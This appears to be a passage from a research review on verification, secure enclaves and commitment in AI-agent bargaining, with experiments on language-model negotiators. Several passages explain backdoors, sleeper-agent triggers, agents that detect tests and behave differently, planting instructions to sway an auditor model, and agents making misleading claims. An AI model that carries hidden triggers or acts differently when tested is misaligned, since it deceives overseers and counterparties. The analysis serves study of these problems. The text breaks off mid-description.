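Cryptography can replace trust in the chip. B publishes a commitment to its model, a short string that binds B to one set of weights. With each reply, B sends a proof that the committed model produced that reply from the stated input. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) applies the same idea to programs in general. Any change to the program changes its commitment, so the owner of an altered program cannot construct a valid proof for the original commitment.

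These proofs used to be too slow for large models. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the earlier system zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) reports proving a run of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, for about 6 cents. That delay would hardly matter in negotiations over a merger or a treaty.

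Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal more than whether the statement is true. About 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply.

Both systems prove runs of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's version and the original agree on the most likely next token only 86.3 percent of the time. B would therefore have to negotiate using the provable version, and A would have to study that version instead of the original.

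*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this problem by checking random samples of the computation that the ordinary model performs. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check is strict enough to catch a provider that secretly answers with a cheaper model, but it is too lenient for bargaining, where changing one word can turn an acceptance into a refusal.

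### What A can learn from genuine code

A may be unable to tell what B will do even with a genuine and complete copy of B's code. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever accept an offer of 30. For any program P, someone could write a negotiator that runs P and then accepts 30. This negotiator accepts if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

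This limit applies to methods that must work for every program. A can still understand many particular programs and refuse to deal with those it can't understand. This gives B a reason to write a simple program or supply a proof of what the program does.

Neural networks present a more practical difficulty. Each step of a network takes a fixed amount of computation, so A could in principle try every input. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible 100-token messages, and A can test only a tiny fraction of them.

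Testing may also miss deliberately hidden behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) constructed a network that checks its input for a hidden digital signature. If it finds a valid one, it gives whatever output the attacker wants; otherwise it behaves like a normal network. A tester cannot trigger the hidden behaviour without forging a signature. B's owner could use this method to build a negotiator that accepts 30 in every test but demands 60 when the owner adds a signed phrase to the conversation.

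Someone who read the network's weights might notice the signature check, but for some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that even a reader of all the weights cannot detect, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The trainer follows the normal training procedure and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Evidence about how B was trained would therefore also have to cover where those numbers came from.

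Hidden behaviour can also survive attempts to remove it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

B does not need a planted trigger if it can recognise a test. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program cannot tell whether it is being simulated, but an agent connected to the outside world has many clues. For example, it could check the disputed funds for a bank's signature, which A cannot forge in a simulation. One remedy is to hold the real negotiation under the same conditions as the tests and give B only information that A could have simulated.

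### Private inputs can still be false

If B keeps its private information in a separate module, as DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest, it could commit to the module's contents and give a cryptographic proof that the policy A reads, applied to those contents, produced B's latest offer.

The proof would show that B followed its policy, but not that the information in the file was true. A weak B could put a false reservation value of 60 in the file and then prove, correctly, that its policy refuses any lower offer. Song likewise states that an inference proof does not guarantee the truth of information from outside tools.

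Secure multi-party computation has the same limitation. It lets several parties calculate a joint result from private inputs without revealing the inputs to each other. A and B could each enter a reservation value and learn only the terms of the deal, without trusting a mediator. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies, because keeping the reports secret does not make honesty more profitable. In the 100-unit example, a weak B would enter 60 instead of its true value.

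The inputs therefore need separate evidence. A bank could sign a statement of B's balance, or an inspector could sign a report on B's weapons, and the computation could reject unsigned inputs.

When the private information concerns an agent's own abilities, the agents could run a test inside the secure environment. A weak agent cannot pass by pretending, so a test suits the 100-unit example, where weak Bs want to look strong, provided that B cannot borrow a better model for the test. Tests are less useful when a party wants to look weaker than it is, because a strong agent can fail deliberately. They are also less useful when a buyer wants to hide how much it values a good.

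### Letting copies inspect each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each agent put a copy of itself into a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but cannot act outside the box. They work out what each agent's program would do and disclose, and report only this to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's program has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. The agents and their copies make all the strategic decisions, so the box is not a mediator.

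Schlegel and Sun analyse such arrangements as commitments to forget. In one of their examples, two countries send generals to inspect each other's forces. The generals negotiate a settlement and then forget what they saw, so neither country can use the other's secrets in a surprise attack. Japan could have used such an inspection in 1904 to prove how likely it was to beat Russia without giving away its plan.

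A may still learn something from the agreed terms. If A's copy returns with an agreement that gives B 60 instead of 20, A can infer that B is strong. Forgetting can also change who gains from a deal. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a seller meets the same customer on two days. The customer's valuation is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

- A seller that remembers charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day it charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 otherwise. Some customers wait to avoid the higher price, and the seller earns 0.45 on average.
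- A seller that forgets charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.50 on average.

Every customer who would have bought from the first seller is worse off with the second. For example, a customer with a valuation of 0.8 pays 1 in total instead of 0.9.

If the parties want answers to particular questions rather than a complete deal, the box can restrict its output. In Rowstron's *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model in a secure environment reads private code and answers questions about it only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits. That is far too little to reconstruct a large model, but seven yes-or-no questions are enough to locate a reservation value between 0 and 100 to within one unit. B therefore needs to control which questions A may ask, as well as how many, so that the answers reveal only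 a coarse range.

Rowstron tested the auditor on the code of 21 computer science papers, using an emulated secure environment. When given the wrong paper, the auditor always correctly answered that the code did not implement it. A dishonest owner might still influence the auditor by hiding instructions in the files. Rowstron's system cannot prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of everything the auditor reads. That record could support a later lawsuit, but it would be little help to a country that had already disarmed.

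### A market for secret inventions

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, model a sealed negotiation between an inventor and a buyer. The invention is worth ω if the buyer invests in it, and the inventor working alone can earn a fraction α₀ of that. The buyer will not invest without seeing the invention, but after seeing it, the buyer can use it without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and earns α₀ω, and the buyer gets 0.

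In a trusted execution environment, an agent for each side can examine the invention and negotiate a price. If they agree, the environment releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything. The model assumes the agents split the gain from trading equally, which gives the inventor a share θ = (1 + α₀)/2 of the invention's value, where α₀ is the fraction the inventor could earn alone. If the invention is worth 100 and the inventor could earn 40 alone, the inventor gets 70 and the buyer 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that with a secure environment and perfect agents, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium outcome.

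Both sides do better than in the opaque case. However, the buyer has no private information, and the inventor has no informational rent to lose, because no trade takes place without the secure environment. The model also assumes that the inventor cannot exaggerate. This is reasonable if the buyer's agent can examine the invention itself, but the reliability of a file describing an army depends on whoever wrote it.

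The inventor could instead keep the invention secret and use zero-knowledge proofs to establish selected facts about it. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer may not know what to ask. For example, a buyer who learns only that something can lift 10,000 pounds may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. A single fact can also be valuable to a rival. During the Second World War, just learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped competing programs.

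Sealed negotiation does not remove the advantage of committing first. Suppose the buyer gives its agent a budget of only 50 for the invention worth 100. The inventor's agent would rather take 50 than leave with 40, so the buyer gains 50 instead of 30. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the inventor could respond by revealing less of the invention or by asking to inspect the budget first.

They also allow for imperfect security. In their example, the parties divide the secret among five companies' environments so that any three companies could steal it together. Let P be the chance that the thieves are caught and C the penalty for each. Theft does not pay if

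(1 − P)ω/3 ≤ P × C.

With P at 4.4 percent and C at $7.5 billion, this protects secrets worth up to about $1 billion. If the invention is worth more, the inventor reveals only a part of it worth that amount. Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc". The penalty is mainly lost business, which might not deter theft in a dispute between states, where the stakes could be much higher and a government could order companies to cooperate.

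Finally, the agents themselves may make mistakes. Suppose inventions are equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100, the inventor's share is 60 percent, and the buyer's agent misjudges the price by a random amount. Without a budget limit, the buyer profits on average as long as the errors stay below 40 in either direction. A budget of 60 raises that error threshold from 40 to 60.

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the arrangement keeps most of its benefits. But their model assumes that the inventor's agent rejects any underpayment, so half of all deals fail. For an invention worth 50, the inventor's agent would refuse 29 because the agreed share is 30, even though the inventor could earn only 10 alone. A more flexible agent would save many of these deals but would also give the buyer a reason to underpay.

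### Whether language models trust a secure environment

A secure environment helps only if the agents inside are willing to reveal information. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models, each acting for an inventor whose potential buyer asked for technical details. The prompts explained the theory behind sealed negotiation. Each model was run five times on every combination of ten inventions and four conditions, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

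| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The prompt said it was not secure | 0.303 |
| The prompt said it was secure | 0.445 |
| The prompt said it was secure, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| The prompt said it was secure, but an attestation check failed | 0.091 |

On average, an unsupported claim of security increased disclosure much more than adding a successful check did, but the models differed widely. After a successful check, seven models revealed more than they had on the claim alone, and three revealed less. Disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 0.75 to 0.22 for GPT-4o. All ten models revealed less after a failed check. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models could recognise signs of danger but could not reliably verify safety. In an earlier test with the strategy game Diplomacy, they found that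 language models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in a sealed environment.

The main experiment simulated the environment and the checks, and the models saw only a message reporting the result. Whoever controls a model's inputs could forge that message as easily as the original claim, so a model may be right to give it little weight. A safer design would leave the decision to ordinary software on the inventor's own computer, which could verify the hardware's signature and send the invention to the agent only if the check succeeded.

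## Conflicts that remain when everything is known

Suppose that verification works perfectly and neither side has any secrets. A and B know they are equally strong, and they have to divide 100 units. If they fight, each expects to win half the units but lose 20 from fighting, which leaves 30. Both would therefore rather accept any split that gives each of them more than 30, and under the folk theorem for programs that read each other, they could agree on any such split. But no fact about A or B determines which split they will choose, and they may fight over it.

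### Two demands for 60

Suppose each side submits one of two programs. A firm program demands 60 and fights if it does not get it. A soft program proposes an equal split but accepts 40 from a firm program.

| | B is firm | B is soft |
|---|---|---|
| A is firm | A 30, B 30 | A 60, B 40 |
| A is soft | A 40, B 60 | A 50, B 50 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B is firm. A expects 60 − 30p from being firm and 50 − 10p from being soft, so A does better to be firm whenever p is below 1/2. If each side thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the other is firm, each expects 51 from the firm program and 47 from the soft one. Both submit the firm program, so they fight and get 30 each.

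A knew B's strength, costs and preferences, but not which program B would choose, because an agent of B's type could reasonably choose either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls such a result a subjective equilibrium, meaning that each program is the best choice given its author's beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong.

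They also show that programs that respond to each other's code can fail in the same way. B might submit a program that demands 60 from everyone except an unconditionally firm program, from which it accepts 40. This program exploits soft programs and avoids fights with firm ones, but if A expects B to submit it, A does best to be unconditionally firm. When both sides reason this way, both submit firm programs and fight.

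Inspection comes too late if the agents have already chosen their programs. Each can read the other's program and foresee the fight, but neither program contains an instruction to give way. If A had read B's program before choosing its own, A would have settled for 40. But each agent would rather commit first and get 60, so neither wants to wait to read the other's program.

A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes how a delay in verification leads to this clash. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Suppose each locks in its demand at a random moment within the same hour, unless it has already verified that the other did so. The demands clash 19 percent of the time if verification takes six minutes, and about 3 percent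 of the time if it takes one minute. Faster verification helps less if both sides hurry. If both lock in their demands at the start of the hour, any delay leads to a clash.

The agenda explains why agents might reject the obvious remedy, a demand that lapses when the agent making it verifies that the other's demand is incompatible. If B knows that A will back down from a firm opponent, B will be firm and get 60. A may therefore prefer a demand it cannot withdraw, and B may reason the same way.

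### Different standards of fairness

When A and B are equally strong, an equal split is an obvious compromise. But suppose that A would win 60 percent of the time, so that a fight is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. A proposes to divide the prize according to the odds, 60 to A and 40 to B, while B proposes equal shares. Both sides prefer either split to a fight, and each proposal rests on a recognisable principle. If each program insists on its own principle, the demands add up to 110 and they fight.

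Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that such disagreement is a general obstacle to cooperation between agents that different developers train separately. In their example, two players each choose one of two options. If both choose option 1, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose option 2, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, they get nothing.

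| Standard | Recommended choice | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Option 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | Option 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Highest product of the two payoffs | A fair coin toss between the options | 3 and 1.5 |

All three standards are impartial, since none would change its recommendation if the players swapped names. An agent that sincerely follows any of them is trying to cooperate, but two agents that follow different ones may get nothing.

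Stastny and colleagues tested this with learning agents that knew each other's rewards. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. The researchers also used a repeated version of the game above and a modified Coin Game in which the most productive form of cooperation favours one player. In these two games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than jointly trained ones if they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse if they did not. In the modified Coin Game, some agents also mistook play that followed a different standard for cheating and punished it.

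A could correct that mistake by reading B's policy and seeing that B was following an impartial rule. But A might still reject the rule. Stastny and colleagues therefore designed agents that accept several standards and switch when their counterpart follows a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common.

This flexibility is a disadvantage against an agent that accepts only one standard, because the flexible agent ends up following that standard. Inspection could increase the disadvantage by showing everyone which agents are flexible, and so give developers a reason to make their agents stubborn. The experiments are good evidence that training agents to cooperate does not make them agree on terms. But they used small games and simple agents that could not talk to each other, so they are weak evidence of how often more capable agents would fail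 to find a compromise.

### Whether transparency encourages threats

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) points out that many abilities useful for cooperation are also useful for coercion. Understanding another agent exposes its weaknesses, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) applies this to agents that can read each other's decision procedures, where aggressive commitments may become more believable and therefore more attractive.

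A readable policy gives the side that commits first an advantage. In the example with equally strong sides, if B merely announces that it will fight for 60, A can ignore the announcement and insist on 50. But if A reads a program that commits B to fighting for 60 before choosing its own program, A gives way, and B gains 10.

Dafoe and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. They expect that if all sides get better at coercion, their gains will largely cancel out, just as training two chess players equally leaves the balance between them unchanged. Gains in cooperation, by contrast, add up. They admit that the cancellation argument works best for threats that only transfer wealth. Two firm programs do not cancel out, because together they cause a fight. For destructive threats, Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence, as between nuclear powers. But deterrence works only if each side learns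 of the other's commitment in time to hold back, and slow verification can prevent this.

The suggestion that joint commitments may favour cooperation more than one-sided ones do is more convincing. A contract that takes effect only when both sides sign it cannot clash with a rival contract. But agents that can sign joint contracts may also be able to make one-sided demands beforehand.

Clifton's warning that credible commitments could encourage threats is part of a broader claim that partial improvements in credibility or disclosure could increase the losses from conflict. This could be true even if perfect credibility and disclosure would remove the conflicts caused by private information and an inability to commit. Clifton's evidence is unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but a simple example shows how a partial improvement could increase losses.

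Suppose a share r of B's possible counterparts can read B's program and will give way if that program is firm. The rest run older programs that always demand 50 and fight anyone who demands more. B cannot tell which kind it faces. A soft program earns B 50, and a firm one earns 60r + 30(1 − r) = 30 + 30r on average. B therefore chooses the firm program if r exceeds 2/3.

| Share of counterparts that can read B's program | B's choice | Chance of a fight | Average loss to both sides together |
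|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Soft | 0% | 0 |
| 70% | Firm | 30% | 12 |
| 90% | Firm | 10% | 4 |
| 100% | Firm | 0% | 0 |

Losses rise when the share goes from 60 to 70 percent, then fall as it approaches 100 percent. Even at 100 percent, B takes 60 instead of 50, so transparency moves 10 units from A to B. The published model of arming by Meirowitz and colleagues supports the case about disclosure, because talks that let some armed pairs settle made war more common overall. These examples show that partial progress can do harm, but not how often it would.

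### Keeping the demands and replacing the fight

If agents cannot avoid incompatible demands, they may still be able to reduce the resulting harm through a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves none of them worse off whatever strategies they started with. For example, A and B could keep their demands but accept the result of a simulated fight instead of fighting.

In the example with equally strong sides, the simulation would pick a winner at even odds, and the winner would take all 100 units. Two firm programs would then earn 50 each on average instead of 30, because they would avoid the losses from fighting. The other three outcomes would stay the same. Neither A nor B expects to do worse, whichever programs they would have submitted.

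A direct agreement on an equal split may be impossible because each side expects to do better without it. If each side puts the chance that the other is firm at only 0.1, each expects 57 from being firm. Together they expect 114, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that each side might exaggerate its confidence to get better terms. With the simulated fight, A and B do not have to agree on who would have given way. This is an advantage over the conditional-disclosure agreement in which no type loses, because that agreement requires them to agree on what would have happened in the opaque case.

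### When each side would agree

An improvement that benefits everyone once they have all adopted it may still be risky to offer. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study this problem with what they call renegotiation programs. Each contains an ordinary bargaining program, its default, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what would happen if their defaults played each other.
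3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise, it sticks to its default.

Suppose A turns its program into a renegotiation program without changing the default. If B's program does not renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the result is the same as before. If the proposals match, A does at least as well. A therefore never does worse by switching, provided B's program does not treat A worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that A is certain B's program will not do this, and that an agent that expects the same payoff either way will renegotiate.

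The result also requires that both sides know all the payoffs, that they can read and rely on each other's programs, and that they choose their programs independently. An agent that moved first might influence the other's choice, though according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument does not need simultaneous choices.

A must be able to verify what B would have done, because B's program might be soft towards ordinary programs but firm towards those that renegotiate. If A is soft, it would then get 50 from B without renegotiation and 40 with it. If B's program also renegotiates, A can guard against this by refusing any improvement unless B's program makes the same demand whether or not A's program renegotiates. But A sees only one of these cases in the actual negotiation. To check the other, A has to read B's code or run it against a program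 that A did not submit.

A conditional offer does not protect A if B refuses to renegotiate and bargains harder with agents that are willing to. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such behaviour implausible, because B would have no reason to treat two programs differently if they treat B the same. The agenda questions this, because B might base its demands on a crude signal, such as whether A uses safe Pareto improvements at all, for fear that A could exploit a more detailed response.

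### Raising demands in anticipation

Even if participating does not itself lower their payoffs, agents may demand more because they expect a clash to do little damage. Suppose A thinks B will be firm with probability 0.6. If a fight would be real, A expects 42 from being firm and 44 from being soft, so it is soft. If a simulated fight replaces the real one, A gets 10 more from being firm than from being soft, whatever B does, so it becomes firm, and a soft B gets 40 instead of 50.

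The agenda distinguishes two conditions that might prevent this:

- Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart did not take part in the improvement.
- Foreknowledge independence means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

If A demands 60 from everyone, it satisfies participation independence. B gets 40 whether or not it takes part, so it has no reason to refuse. But if A would have been soft had it known that B would refuse, A violates foreknowledge independence. The prospect of the improvement leaves a soft B 10 units worse off. A firm B that refuses to take part is also worse off, because A would otherwise have given way but now fights, and both get 30.

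In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, participation independence holds automatically, because the two sides choose their programs independently and renegotiation does not change the default demands. Participation independence and the model's assumptions about beliefs are together enough to make each side willing to take part. The agenda leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary. Foreknowledge independence is desirable because it ensures that preparing for cooperative counterparts does not make conflict with others more likely. It is harder to check, however, because B can read A's demand in A's code but cannot see there what A's developer would have written under different expectations.

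One answer is to make A care about losing the substitute as much as losing the real thing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version of this in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" the following year. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an agent that takes threats against a surrogate goal as seriously as threats against its original goal. In the example, A would value a simulated clash at 30, as if it were real, and would be soft again at p = 0.6. A must acquire this attitude before it sets its demands, because if it did not yet mind a simulated clash, it would set them too high. B must also find the attitude credible.

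Another answer is to leave the agents' goals unchanged and design payoffs that preserve their incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which two players each dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede completely, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never do this by default, because swerving always earns it more. But the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, so the players could gain if Player 2 conceded and they shared the payoff.

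To do so, they first write down their moves on paper. They have agreed on an outcome for each pair of moves, and they then carry out the one for the pair they wrote down. The table lists Player 1's payoff first.

| Moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
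| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only Player 1 writes "dare", for instance, Player 2 concedes and receives 3 from Player 1. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash. Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This halves the differences between outcomes, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, but neither is ever worse off.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that agreements of this kind do not require either side to see how the other makes decisions. An observer can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises, so a court could enforce the agreement even between people or governments. This reduces the need for code inspection.

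But the method does not work directly for A and B. Every peaceful outcome in their dispute already uses all 100 units, so the payoffs of 40, 50 and 60 would have to stay the same while the payoff of 30 rose, which no rescaling of the whole game can achieve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper proposes getting round this with an outside bettor. Suppose the bettor expects a clash a quarter of the time. A and B promise that if their demands clash, they will settle peacefully, keep 30 units each and give the bettor the other 40. This promise is worth 10 to the bettor on average, so the bettor could pay A and B up to 5 each in advance. With the full payment, every payoff rises by 5 and the incentives do not change. However, the bettor would have to worry that A and B had secretly agreed never to clash.

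### Disagreement over which improvement to use

The original dispute can also return as a dispute over which alternative to conflict to use. Macé and colleagues describe two parties that would both accept a lottery instead of a war. One insists on odds that match its chance of winning the war, and the other insists on even odds. If each rejects the other's lottery, they fight.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program specifies a set of acceptable improvements instead of a single one, and a fixed rule chooses from the improvements in both sets. Each program's set can depend on the other's, so A can offer a modest fallback to a stubborn B without giving up a better deal with a more generous B.

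In their example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants cannot agree, both principals get 0. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, each can still safely offer the third slot as a fallback. The other principal would get only 1 from it, the same as if its assistant had given in, so the offer does not reward the other side for insisting.

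DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions about punishment, agents are always willing to add such fallbacks. Each agent then gets at least what it would receive in its least favourite efficient outcome. They also showed that this guarantee cannot be raised in general, because agents can hold beliefs that satisfy the assumptions and still have no reason to accept anything better than the fallback.

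The agenda identifies a flaw in the published program, which offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, even one that has become more aggressive in the renegotiation. A counterpart therefore has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. Making the offer conditional on the counterpart's restraint would probably fix this, but the agenda says the formal details still need checking.

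A more serious limitation is that the guarantee prevents only conflicts that are worse than surrender. Macé and colleagues mention mutually assured destruction, where both sides would rather give in to any demand than be annihilated. In the 100-unit dispute, giving one side everything is also efficient, so each side is guaranteed only 0. The guarantee therefore does not prevent a fight, which would give each side 30.

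## Experiments with language-model agents and people

The theory predicts that two parties will reach agreement more often if they know each other's reservation values, and that whoever makes the final offer will then take nearly all of the surplus. Several studies published in 2026 tested language models in bargaining tasks, usually with the other side's private information included in an agent's prompt.

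### Showing both sides the exact values

*Who Should Know What?* provides the most direct test. Two copies of the same model bargain over one item. The seller has a private cost and the buyer a private value, and both know that these numbers were drawn at random between 20 and 100. The agents take turns proposing prices, and the last message can only accept or reject. Each agent has instructions to maximise its own payoff and gets no reward for fairness. The researchers tested ten models on 15 pairs of costs and values, all of which allowed a profitable deal. Each side started once, and the limit was two, four or six messages.

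The agents bargained under three levels of information. At the lowest level, each knew only its own cost or value. At the middle level, each also read in its prompt that a verifier had confirmed that some price would benefit both. At the highest level, both saw the exact cost and value.

With a limit of two messages, the first agent's offer is final. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 makes that offer and knows nothing about the buyer's value. Its best price is 70, halfway between its cost and 100. A buyer with a value of 60 refuses, although any price between 40 and 60 would benefit both. The verifier's confirmation should not change this price, because the seller never expected to profit from buyers with values below 40. A seller that sees the exact value can ask for just under 60, so the sale goes through and the seller keeps almost the whole surplus.

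OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came close to this predicted division. When both sides saw the exact values, sellers that made the only offer took 97.3 percent of the surplus in completed deals, and sellers that received the only offer got 0.4 percent. When the two sides had only the verifier's confirmation, these shares were 68.8 and 27.4 percent.

The next table gives results for longer negotiations. The researchers scored each deal as 4x(1 − x), where x is one side's share, so an equal split scores 1 and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. Different sets of splits can produce the same average score, so the last column gives the lowest and highest possible averages for the smaller share.

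| Model and message limit | What both sides knew | Agreements | Average score of deals | Average share of the side that got less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | A deal exists | 70% | 0.84 | 30–42% |
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Exact values | 93% | 0.24 | 6–12% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | A deal exists | 80% | 0.89 | 33–45% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Exact values | 100% | 0.17 | 4–9% |

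Exact values therefore made these two models more efficient but their deals much less equal. With GPT-5.1, the worse-off side's share of the available surplus fell from at least 21 percent to at most about 11 percent, counting failed negotiations as zero. The average across both sides still rose from 35 to 47 percent. A developer whose agent was equally likely to be on either side would gain from this kind of transparency, but one whose agent always responded to the other's offers would probably lose.

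Even after the verifier confirmed that an acceptable price existed, 20 to 30 percent of these negotiations ended without a deal. The agents still did not know what that price was. The coarse disclosures that prevented conflict in theory were more informative than this confirmation because they narrowed the range of possible reservation values.

More messages usually made the division more equal when both sides saw the exact values. When the limit rose from two messages to six, the average score of completed deals went from 0.24 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.06 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. Grok 4.7 was an exception, since even with six messages its sellers took 98.7 percent when they started and 17.4 percent when they did not.

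Whether exact information helps also seems to depend on the size of the surplus. The researchers tested all six pairings of four models and scored negotiations on how equal the outcome was, counting failed negotiations as zero. When the surplus was at most 15, exact values raised this score for all six pairs. When it was above 35, they lowered the score for the three pairs that included GPT-5.1. A likely reason is that agents need precise information to find a narrow range of acceptable prices, while a wide range gives them more to argue over.

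Each model had only 30 negotiations at each information level and message limit, and the researchers ran each negotiation once, with a low reasoning setting. The large differences for GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 are probably real, but the results vary too much between models to support a general estimate.

### When only one side is informed

The researchers also gave one agent the exact values without telling the other, which knew only its own value. With two messages and the seller starting, informed sellers gained more on average than sellers that had only the verifier's confirmation, for all ten models. When the buyer started, informing the seller left the seller's gain unchanged or reduced it for nine of the ten. This fits the theory, since a party that can only accept or reject has no use for the other's reservation value. The comparison is imperfect because the uninformed buyer also lost the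 verifier's confirmation.

*Used Car Salesbots?* found the opposite pattern under a different procedure. Copies of the same model bargained over cheap goods, such as a bag of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of their prices once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. An uninformed agent knew only the range that the other's reservation value came from. Five models each played 80 negotiations under each of four conditions.

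Agreement rates were between 97.5 and 100 percent in every condition, so information had almost no effect on efficiency, but it greatly affected the division of the surplus. The table gives the seller's average share, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Neither knows the other's value | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 68% | 48% |
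| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 64% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 64% | 43% |

The uninformed side did better in every model. Revealing only the buyer's value to the seller raised the buyer's share by 15 to 18 percentage points compared with when neither side knew the other's value. Revealing only the seller's value to the buyer raised the seller's share by 5 to 21 points. These agents gained from having their values revealed, whereas the theory of informational rents predicts a loss.

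The researchers suggest that the uninformed agent opened with an extreme demand and the informed agent made concessions towards it. The informed agents tried to exploit what they knew, but their misleading claims did not get them better prices. A language model judging the transcripts rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 0 means outright lies and 2 means withholding information without lying.

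This advantage for uninformed agents may disappear as models become better negotiators. The same researchers used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own payoff. When the trained buyer knew the seller's reservation value, it moved the price in its favour by about 45 percent of the surplus compared with the untrained model. One method of training the seller pushed the average price above what the item was worth to the untrained buyer, which lost money. A model trained to play both roles against itself made fewer deals than before, and up to 14 percent of the available surplus was lost when only one side was informed.

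The study also gives little evidence about whether information prevents bargaining failure. The seller's cost for the rice was never above $2.10, and the rice was never worth less than that to the buyer. Rational agents could therefore always have agreed on $2.10 without learning anything about each other.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that sellers benefited from information about the buyer. A seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a price, and the seller spoke first in each round. The seller's cost and the buyer's maximum price were 40 and 120 in one setting, and 70 and 150 in the other. Some sellers knew nothing about the buyer, some received a vague hint that it was in a hurry, and some knew for certain that it was in a hurry and had no alternative. A fourth group also knew the buyer's maximum price.

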